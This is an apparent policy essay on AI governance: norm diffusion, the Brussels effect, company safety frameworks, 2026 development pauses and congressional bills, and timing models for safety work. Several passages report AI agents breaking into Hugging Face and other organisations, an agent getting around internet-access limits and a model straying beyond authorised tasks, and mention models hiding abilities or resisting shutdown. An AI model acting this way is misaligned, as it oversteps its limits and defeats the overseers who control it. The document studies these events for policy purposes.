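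Funding more research may also produce little that matters. The winners in Myers's study wrote more papers but did not publish them in better journals. The number of papers is an even weaker measure in AI safety, because a hundred studies of chatbot politeness might reduce existential risk less than one method for detecting a model that sabotages its own tests. Someone evaluating the Alignment Project should therefore ask which developers changed a test, a training method or a decision to release a model because of work the project funded.

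Developers do not always use existing safety methods, as SaferAI's ratings show. A grant can improve these methods but cannot make a company use them. Research has a better chance of changing a developer's behaviour when a regulator needs the result. For example, an institute could pay for a better test of whether models conceal their abilities. If a law like the testing law then required developers to pass it, they could no longer ignore the research.

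## Do norms and rules spread?

A law can affect people it does not bind, either by changing what they consider normal or by leading companies and governments elsewhere to adopt its rules. The hypothetical testing law would need both effects to have much influence after its repeal. Psychologists have measured how court rulings change norms, and legal scholars have studied how EU rules spread outside the EU. The promises AI companies have made and broken since 2024 provide a more direct test.

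### What a court ruling changed

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry in every state. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) studied whether the ruling changed people's own opinions or only their idea of what other Americans thought, which psychologists call a perceived norm.

Before the Supreme Court ruled on gay marriage, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 people, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Some participants read that experts expected the Court to rule for gay marriage, and others read that experts expected the opposite. The expert opinions were fake, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* explains. People who expected a favourable ruling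 thought more Americans supported gay marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

The real ruling had less effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Just after the decision, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing, and they still thought so weeks later. Their own opinions did not reliably change. The pattern was the same for liberals and conservatives.

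In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, researchers from Paluck's laboratory later wrote that this jump was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. That is hard to take literally, because personal support rose over that time by about 20 percentage points in Pew's polls. They also raised a more important doubt, that people might have been responding to the Court's authority or to the weddings and parades that followed.

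A later ruling helps separate these explanations. In 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, although most Americans wanted abortion to remain legal. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues found that people's estimates of public support for legal abortion then rose by 2.4 percentage points in a group they interviewed repeatedly and 2.0 points in separate samples. The perceived norm therefore moved against the ruling, while personal opinions about whether abortion should be legal barely changed. Clark and colleagues think coverage of opposition to the ruling caused the shift. They first asked about perceived norms after a draft of the ruling had leaked, so their figures miss any change the leak caused.

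An AI law might therefore fail to create the norm lawmakers want if the public mostly hears from angry opponents. It could also damage the perceived legitimacy of the body that issues it. In the repeated survey, the abortion ruling lowered Democrats' rating of the Court's legitimacy by 11.3 points and raised Republicans' by 7.8.

Personal opinions sometimes change too, especially when the decision is local. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not, bias had been falling but rose after the US Supreme Court's ruling, Inverse reports. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspects that people there felt their values were threatened, and that the backlash has since faded. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed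 the same Iowans before and after their state's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage, and found that some had changed their attitudes.

States that legalised early probably differed from the others in ways that also affected bias, so the local decision may not be the only cause of the improvement. Still, the backlash suggests that a rule made in Brussels may not win over engineers in San Francisco. A Californian law, or a standard that the engineers' own profession wrote, may have a better chance.

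### Which norms matter inside an AI company

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model is hiding an ability, and that investigating would delay its release by a month. She is worried but says nothing, because she thinks her colleagues would call her alarmist. A testing law could lead her to speak up without making her more worried, because she would expect her colleagues to take her side. For employees who already have doubts, the perceived norm may matter more than any change in their beliefs about the risk.

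Reading about a law once would probably not be enough to establish a norm. Prentice and Paluck, in *Social change via social norms*, describe norms as hypotheses that people keep checking against what they see. A hotel guest who reads that most guests reuse their towels will notice whether the housekeeping cart is full of used ones. An engineer who reads about a law that requires testing will likewise notice whether her managers ever delay a release because of a test. If they never do, she will conclude that testing is just paperwork.

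Personal beliefs matter more where colleagues cannot see what someone does, or where one person has the final say. A chief executive who thinks the danger is imaginary can follow the norm in public and still approve a secret training run. Beliefs would also matter if the law were repealed, because employees would then need their own reasons to keep testing.

Frontier developers train models in private, so an executive who holds back cannot tell whether competitors are doing the same, and may assume that they are not. Requiring developers to report training runs and incidents could support a norm of restraint, as long as officials publish enough for companies to see each other comply.

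However, these studies asked people what they thought and did not measure their behavior. Most people also lose nothing by accepting someone else's marriage, whereas a company could lose billions of dollars by delaying a model. The ruling is good evidence that a government can quickly change what people believe others accept, but much weaker evidence that such a change would lead an AI company to give up a lead.

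### How EU rules reach other countries

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed early forecast of whether the EU's AI rules would spread. It builds on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung call the effect de facto when companies apply an EU rule abroad and de jure when other governments copy it.

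A company facing a new EU rule must decide whether to keep selling in the EU and, if so, whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or maintain a second one for other countries. Suppose it earns €2 billion a year in the EU and compliance costs €300 million, so it stays. Maintaining a second version would cost €100 million, while selling the compliant one elsewhere would lose €50 million in sales. The company therefore sells one version everywhere, and customers in Brazil get the European protections. If the compliant version lost €400 million in sales abroad, the company would maintain two versions.

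Siegmann and Anderljung identify five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate it.
- The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- Officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
- Customers and companies do not leave when compliance raises prices or lowers quality.
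- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

For AI, the last condition depends on how early in development a company has to make the change. A company can easily show Europeans a notice that they are talking to a chatbot and leave it out elsewhere. But if a rule governs how the model is trained, the company would have to train a second model to offer a non-compliant version. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expect it to make companies more likely to sell a single version.

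A duty to test for dangerous abilities spreads only in part. Once a company has tested a model to comply with European rules, it has the results wherever it operates. But if the test reveals a danger, the company can keep the model out of Europe and still release it in America. The duty therefore spreads knowledge of dangers more easily than the restraint needed to reduce the risk of extinction.

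Governments copy EU rules for several reasons. They may think the rules are good, or learn of them through international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rule at home so that local competitors bear the cost too. The EU can also demand similar rules as a condition of trade, though Siegmann and Anderljung considered this implausible for AI. They found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that had clearly spread through lobbying by companies, though American and Californian rules have often spread that way.

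Some reasons for copying have little to do with a law's quality. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, a forum post, suggests that foreign officials may lack the time or expertise to write their own law, or may want somebody to blame if it fails. More usefully, they can wait and see what goes wrong in Europe. The post's author thinks newcomers to the subject pay too much attention to the Brussels effect and too little to these other kinds of influence.

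A copied law may also change very little. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, but the directive had led to little litigation even in Europe. China's 2021 data-protection law protects citizens from companies much as the EU's law does, but not from the state. A government that copied an AI law in the same way could restrict private developers and exempt its own AGI project.

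### The forecast and what followed

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act. They thought companies would be most likely to follow the high-risk rules in other countries too, for products such as medical devices and software that manages workers. The European Commission estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market and that compliance would add 6–10% to their development costs. An earlier study for the Commission had put the increase as high as 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the bans would rarely spread, because a ban removes a product from the European market instead of changing it.

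They expected smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy the Act. They thought China might too, but doubted that the US federal government would, except perhaps after American states had done so first. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU.

Nobody can yet test the main forecast, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and later. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also considered it too early to measure the Act's influence, but found the first signs discouraging. The declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit covered many of the same concerns as the Act without citing it. China and all the EU's members supported the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Trump administration was pressing the EU not to enforce its digital laws, and DeepSeek's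 success had made China less interested in cooperating on regulation.

Crum argues that AI differs from the earlier technologies whose rules spread from the EU. The EU's data-protection law, which influenced California's law and a Brazilian law of 2020, dealt with privacy, a problem governments already understood. With AI, nobody knows which measures work, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of its content to later standards. He therefore expects "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules, watch each other's results and copy selectively, with the EU learning as much from others as they learn from it.

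In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok gives a political reason for a weaker Brussels effect. Many countries want leading AI companies of their own and models trained on their own languages, which makes them less willing to accept a foreign standard. The United States and China support their industries with subsidies and export controls, and some European governments and companies complain that the EU's AI Act burdens start-ups. The EU still has a large market, but Mok thinks it can no longer count on the market's size to spread its rules.

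Developments in America since then fit Crum's account better than the original forecast. The states did pass laws first, and members of Congress followed with bills. But American drafters used the computing threshold from Biden's executive order instead of the EU's lower one. Like the EU, they expect developers to write down how they will manage catastrophic risks, but companies were doing this before any legislature required it. Most of the largest American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, but that doesn't show whether they would take the same precautions with a model they never offered in Europe.

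Wider influence would not always be good. Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that the Act uses product-safety law to protect fundamental rights and that this is the wrong tool, so the Act's success abroad would spread the mistake. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that if other countries are going to copy the Act, improving its text matters more than its effect in Europe alone would suggest.

The de facto effect would probably weaken if AI advanced in sudden jumps. While progress is gradual, companies earn money from each new version and have good reason to keep their European customers. If one breakthrough could give a developer overwhelming wealth or power, getting there first would matter much more than keeping those customers for another year. Three of the five conditions could then fail: the EU market would no longer be large compared with the potential gain, developers would leave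 if EU rules slowed them down, and EU governments might block strict rules that conflicted with their national interests. The EU would also have few ways to restrain a race between foreign powers.

Sudden progress wouldn't necessarily lead to such a race, since executives frightened by it might welcome rules that also slowed their rivals. But the Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell products in Europe. A developer close to AGI might use its best model only to develop the next one, and the EU would then have little leverage over it.

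### What developers promised in Seoul

AI companies have also made safety promises that no law required. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do this.

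METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, so eight of the 20 companies had missed the deadline, and nobody could fine them for it. The promise accounts for at most nine of the 12, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. Some of the other nine companies might have followed those three anyway.

Publishing a safety framework is easier than keeping a promise to stop work on a model. SaferAI's low ratings suggest that even the best frameworks left out much of what good risk management requires, and Anthropic, the company SaferAI rated highest, has already weakened its commitment to stop.

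In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But it also removes the promise in a close race. If three companies are a few weeks apart and all adopt the same condition, none of them has to stop, however dangerous their models are.

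The change came less than two months after California began requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. The timing is consistent with a legal duty leading companies to promise less, but the wording of the new policy suggests competition was the reason, and Anthropic might have made the same change without the law.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, developers began pausing some work voluntarily. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, using rewards) that it used to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments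 for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

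These pauses count against the view that developers always put competition first. Both companies stopped valuable work without a court order, and Anthropic did so even though its new policy might not have required it. They gave up some of their lead, but not much. A two-week pause uses up about a sixth of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, while a six-month pause would leave the developer three months behind.

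The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Their agents had attacked real organisations, and another breach could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Both companies were in trouble in the same summer, so neither had to pause while the other raced ahead. Companies would face much less pressure to stop if a model seemed dangerous only in private tests, or if the danger seemed likely to appear only in the next generation of models. An existential catastrophe would have to be prevented the first time, because nobody could learn from it afterwards, but the pauses are better evidence that companies will stop after a public accident than that they will stop in time to prevent the first one.

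Some executives tried to turn the pauses into a common practice. In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. The evaluators could help Anthropic and OpenAI trust each other's restraint, but they could not tell either company what Meta was doing.

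### The White House accord

Later in September, Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to AP, it relies largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord covers more of the industry than Amodei's and Altman's promises, since it includes Meta, Google, xAI and the leading maker of AI chips. Because the six executives signed it publicly, each also has a reason to think that rivals accept outside scrutiny. This is the kind of perceived norm that changed after the marriage ruling. The norm will last only if the executives see each other act on it, and a company has no legal duty to delay a release if its auditor finds a danger.

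Opponents of regulation can use the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. But several bills were still circulating in Congress in early December, AP reported. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because states had begun to pass laws.

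A voluntary norm seems more likely to become law when it places little burden on companies. Most of the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when legislators began to require them, so the requirement added little work for those companies and was easy for legislators to describe. The norm made the law easier to pass but probably also weaker, because legislators wrote down what companies were already willing to do. The promise to stop developing a dangerous model was far more burdensome, and no legislature had made it compulsory before Anthropic dropped its version.

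If the accord's signatories hire independent auditors and give them real access, the auditors will develop methods and experience that compulsory audits under the FRONTIER Act could then use. But if the companies treat the accord as a substitute for that law, competition will eventually put pressure on the audits too. A developer with a three-month lead would lose a third of it by giving an auditor another month to examine its model, and a voluntary accord gives the developer no assurance that its rivals would wait.

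## How the time left before AGI changes the balance

A president can sign an order on AI in a day, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Training a group of experts takes years, but they may then advise governments for decades. How soon AGI arrives partly determines which of the two does more to reduce the risk.

### Capacity first, targeted work later

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) begins with what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would prevent it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that she picked the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it without her. Taken alone, this effect makes an hour of work more valuable the later it is done.

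Some kinds of work benefit from an early start, though. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if someone corrects its course early. A person who earns a degree or gains political influence early has more years to use it. Recruits can find more recruits, and Ord thinks one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warns that a movement can also grow so fast that it loses its values or collapses. Some research also has stages that must each be finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

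He guessed, without offering data, that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He therefore recommended building capacity for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. For policy, this means training people and building institutions first and writing detailed rules later, much as Dafoe's model suggests.

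Ord's timetable relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade he set aside for building capacity ended in 2024. Someone who accepts his reasoning and expects AGI around 2030 should now favour targeted work, including binding rules.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a reason to do some targeted work immediately. Only people already working on the problem can prepare for AGI that comes soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for AGI that comes late. Less total work will go into preparing for the early case, so each extra hour spent on it adds more.

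He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Work aimed at early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). A second model, in which work attracts more work, gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem. The estimates varied widely. One colleague put the resource ratio at 1.4 instead of ten, which would cut the first result to about 0.5.

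### Two clocks

A simple formula quantifies the same trade-off for policies. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a 50% chance of arriving within *m* years. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is then 2^(−t/m). Suppose also that a policy adopted today takes *L* years to start working, and that its effect then has a half-life of *h* years. The chance that it still works *t* years after it starts working is then 2^(−t/h).

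For the policy to be working when AGI arrives, AGI must arrive after the *L* years of preparation but before the policy lapses. The probability that it doesn't arrive during preparation is 2^(−L/m). The chance that it then arrives before the policy lapses doesn't depend on how long preparation took, because the arrival rate is constant and so the median remaining wait is still *m* years.

Write the yearly rate of arrival as a = ln 2/m and the rate of lapse as b = ln 2/h. In a short interval *dt* at time *t* after the policy starts working, AGI arrives with probability a·e^(−at) dt, and the policy is still working with probability e^(−bt). Adding up the product over all later times gives:

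∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at)·e^(−bt) dt = a/(a + b) = h/(h + m)

The chance that the policy is working when AGI arrives is therefore:

2^(−L/m) × h/(h + m)

An executive order might need one year to have any effect and have a half-life of four years, the length of a presidential term. A cohort of trained experts might need five years and have influence with a half-life of 15 years. If the median wait for AGI is three years, the order scores 0.79 × 0.57 = 0.45 and the cohort scores 0.31 × 0.83 = 0.26. If the median is 20 years, the order falls to 0.97 × 0.17 = 0.16 and the cohort rises to 0.84 × 0.43 = 0.36. The scores are equal when the median is a little over five years.

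These inputs are illustrative. Biden's executive order lasted 15 months, and nobody has measured the half-life of a cohort. If one in five members left the field each year, the half-life would be about three years, and the cohort would do worse than the order even with a median of 20 years until AGI (0.11 versus 0.16).

The formula also leaves out how much good or harm a policy does while it works. With a median of three years until AGI, the order is about 1.7 times as likely as the cohort to be working when AGI arrives, but the cohort would still be the better choice if it did twice as much good. With a 20-year median, the cohort is about 2.2 times as likely as the order to be working, but a sufficiently powerful order could outweigh that advantage.

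If the chance of AGI arriving stays the same each year, nobody gets a warning that it is close. After ten years without AGI, the median wait is the same as at the start. Ord's advice to leave targeted work until late assumes that people will recognise the late years when they come. If they won't, a government that wants an order in force when it is needed has to keep renewing it.

Both policies may also have effects that outlast them. Biden's order left an institute and a threshold, and a cohort may train its own successors. Signs that AGI is close could make a government strengthen its rules or abandon them in a race, so the two clocks are not really independent. A rule that slows development also changes *m*. The formula compares only policies that start today. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a fuller model, in which a single funder decides how much to spend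 each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

### Forecasts that disagree

Ord's more recent essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, brings together forecasts by several well-informed people, who disagree about what to forecast as well as when it will happen:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (early 2025) | AI comparable to a country full of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
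| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

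Kokotajlo's median date for AGI is now about four years away, which gives the order 0.42 and the cohort 0.33. Ord's median is about 12 years away, which gives the order 0.24 and the cohort 0.42. The eight-year difference between these two serious forecasts is therefore enough to reverse the ranking.

Ord thinks it is a mistake to plan around a median. His own 80% range for AGI's arrival runs from three to 100 years. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, considers 2028 the most likely single year but sees only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2050. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the present presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A minister who heard only "2030" would miss most of this uncertainty. In an interview recorded that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI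 timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

A broad forecast is a reason to do both kinds of work. Someone who gives equal weight to a three-year and a 20-year median would give the order and the cohort the same score, 0.31. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that people who work on AI risk put too little into projects of five years or more, while governments and most of academia do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

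Detailed rules are also harder to write if AGI arrives late. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord's essay. He suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the industry, and that American export controls may have pushed China into making better chips than its rivals. A rule tailored to today's companies would then be out of date even if nobody had repealed it, so it would have a short half-life in the model.

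The calculation is different for founding documents, because a well-designed treaty has value only if people are still in control after AGI. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that anyone trying to improve the long-term future must consider both how much they can improve it and how likely humanity is to avoid an AI takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50% if AGI comes soon and 80% if it comes late. A clause that would add 10 units of value if there were no takeover then has an expected value of 5 units in the first case and 8 in the second. According to the essay, the odds are likely to be better with more time, partly because AI would probably advance less abruptly and institutions could respond better. However, a drafter might have more influence in a short and chaotic period, which would raise the value of their work if AGI comes soon.

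### Policy windows

Governments pass laws at an uneven rate. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections or public opinion change what is politically possible, all more or less separately. A policy window opens when a new problem or political change lets somebody attach a ready proposal to it. The window usually closes soon, because attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

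Some policy windows open on a schedule. For example, the US Congress passes a defence bill every year, and legislators try to add other measures to it. When a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed drew attention to chip exports in November 2026, members of both parties revised language from four existing bills and tried to put it into that year's defence bill, as Lau and colleagues report. Other windows open after accidents, whose timing is unpredictable. A proposal's preparation time, the *L* in the formula, therefore includes the wait for a window.

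Leicht expects the most important window for policy to open between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, when public attention will make governments willing to consider drastic measures, some sensible and some disastrous. Until then, he argues, people will know too little to write good policy for superintelligence, and most detailed proposals written today will miss the point.

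Political conditions may also be at their worst when this window opens. AGI could put office workers out of work in every region at once. Countries without access to it could fall far behind, and some might attack before a rival's lead became decisive. Legislators would receive so many alarming reports that they would struggle to tell which ones mattered. Leicht therefore recommends working now on job losses, fair access to AI, and governments' understanding of the technology. His argument assumes some years between AGI and superintelligence, and he accepts that it would not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion.

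### Where the FRONTIER Act came from

Events in 2026 provide an earlier and much milder test of whether preparation matters. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. If preparation matters, we would expect legislators to have used drafts, people and institutions that already existed.

The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July, a week after the disclosure. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that its sponsors had already developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from early June. Many of its provisions predate that draft.

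The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes back to Biden's 2023 order. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk comes almost word for word from California's SB 53 (copy at Counsel Stack). Both define it as a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's legislators added exemptions in 2025 for publicly available information and for lawful activity by the federal government. The federal bill includes both exemptions.

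SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law's findings also cite an expert report on frontier AI policy (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Research and advocacy therefore contributed to a state law that later supplied wording for a federal bill.

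Other states drew on SB 53 before federal lawmakers did. New York's leaders used it as the framework for the RAISE Act, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), and Mondaq reports that a later amendment brought the act's thresholds into line with California's. Illinois also used SB 53 as a model but added a yearly audit by an outside body, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The June federal draft built on that audit requirement, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three state laws as targets of the July bill's limits on state regulation, so the sponsors clearly knew of them.

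The bill's licensed private verifiers had a different origin. Fathom, a nonprofit, had been promoting a system in which a government sets safety goals and competing organisations check whether companies meet them. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot of this system on 6 May 2026, a month before the federal draft appeared, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom says it developed and championed the model, and it has an interest in claiming credit, but the dates at least show that the idea did not begin with Congress. In August, California's legislature passed a similar bill that Fathom sponsored, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

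### What the incidents and the election changed

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly predates the breach, although it looks like a reaction to it. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on 23 July that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the breach public. Its central requirement, that companies be able to shut down their models, also resembles the "full shutdown" rule in SB 1047, which California Compute's *SB 1047 Explained* describes.

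Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors of the "AI Kill Switch" bill, makes Kingdon's point in *AI already too powerful*: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The incidents gave him a stronger argument for a bill he already had. By 6 August he was saying that the hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

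People already working on AI policy mattered too. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had proposed a bill in June to have companies report models that evade oversight or resist shutdown. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, supported the bill from the start. In November Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly with help from members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Voters also elected Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House.

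The June draft would also have given CAISI, which already exists, a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is more than ten times Bullock's estimate of its funding.

This supports the claim that legislators use what is already available. It is much weaker evidence that the incidents created an opportunity to legislate, because Illinois's legislature had already passed its law in May and the White House had issued an order in early June asking for early access to AI models. Congress might have received much the same FRONTIER Act if nobody had broken into Hugging Face.

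Kingdon's theory makes it easy to miss a drawback of preparation, which is that a ready draft reflects what was politically possible when it was written. SB 53 was a weaker successor to a vetoed bill, so Congress started with language that had already been weakened. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although more efficient training methods could make a smaller model dangerous. Fathom itself asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe became imminent. The bolder proposals came later, including the SAFE AI Act and the ban on superintelligence, and Representative Trahan expanded incident reporting in her November revision. If Congress had rushed to pass the July text, the law would have been weaker than what its members were proposing by the autumn.

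Congress moved slowly. Eleven bills carrying most of the June draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As a single bill, the draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. None of the safety bills had become law by early December. Existing drafts had shaped what Congress discussed but did not produce the votes to override a veto.

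The election may also have created an opportunity to act on electricity costs rather than on the risks of frontier AI. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question didn't separate AI from data centres, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. A week later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that also deals with the effect of data centres on electricity costs. A politician could reasonably conclude that the public wants cheaper power more than it wants audits of frontier models.

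If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, large developers would have at least another year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. The chance that AGI would arrive during a one-year delay is about 3% if the median time to AGI is 20 years, and 21% if it is three years.

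## How to estimate the effect of each kind of intervention

Estimating the effect of an intervention requires giving each necessary step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. A rule that is in force when AGI arrives can still fail if it doesn't cover the dangerous developer or the developer ignores it, and a trained adviser may never hold an influential post. The numbers in the examples below are invented to show the method, and readers with better estimates can substitute them.

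### A direct rule

Suppose a group is deciding whether to campaign for a rule like the testing law. It needs five inputs:

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| How much the campaign adds to the chance of adoption | 0.02 |
| Chance that the rule is in force when AGI arrives | 0.45 |
| Chance that it covers the developer that matters | 0.6 |
| Chance that the developer obeys | 0.5 |
| Fall in existential risk if all this happens | 0.02 |

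The expected fall in risk is:

0.02 × 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.000054

That is 54 in a million, or about 430,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

The first input is the difference between the probability that the rule is adopted with the campaign and the probability without it. If these are 32% and 30%, the input is 0.02. Entering 0.32 would credit the campaign with laws that would have passed anyway and make the result 16 times too large. The campaign may also only bring forward a rule that a later government would have adopted. If there is a 30% chance that a similar rule would be in force by the time AGI arrives even without the campaign, the result falls by 30%, to 38 in a million.

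The second input is the figure calculated earlier for an executive order, assuming a median wait of three years for AGI. A statute would probably take longer to pass and last longer, so it needs its own figure.

Each probability must be conditional on the success of the earlier steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the next government takes AI risk seriously. If it does, the campaign adds 0.04 to the chance that the rule is adopted, and developers obey the rule with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, the campaign adds nothing, and developers would obey with probability only 0.2. Averaged over the two cases, the campaign adds 0.02 and the probability of obedience is 0.5, which are the values in the table. But the campaign makes a difference only if the government takes AI risk seriously, so the estimate should use 0.8 instead of 0.5, which raises it from 54 to 86 in a million.

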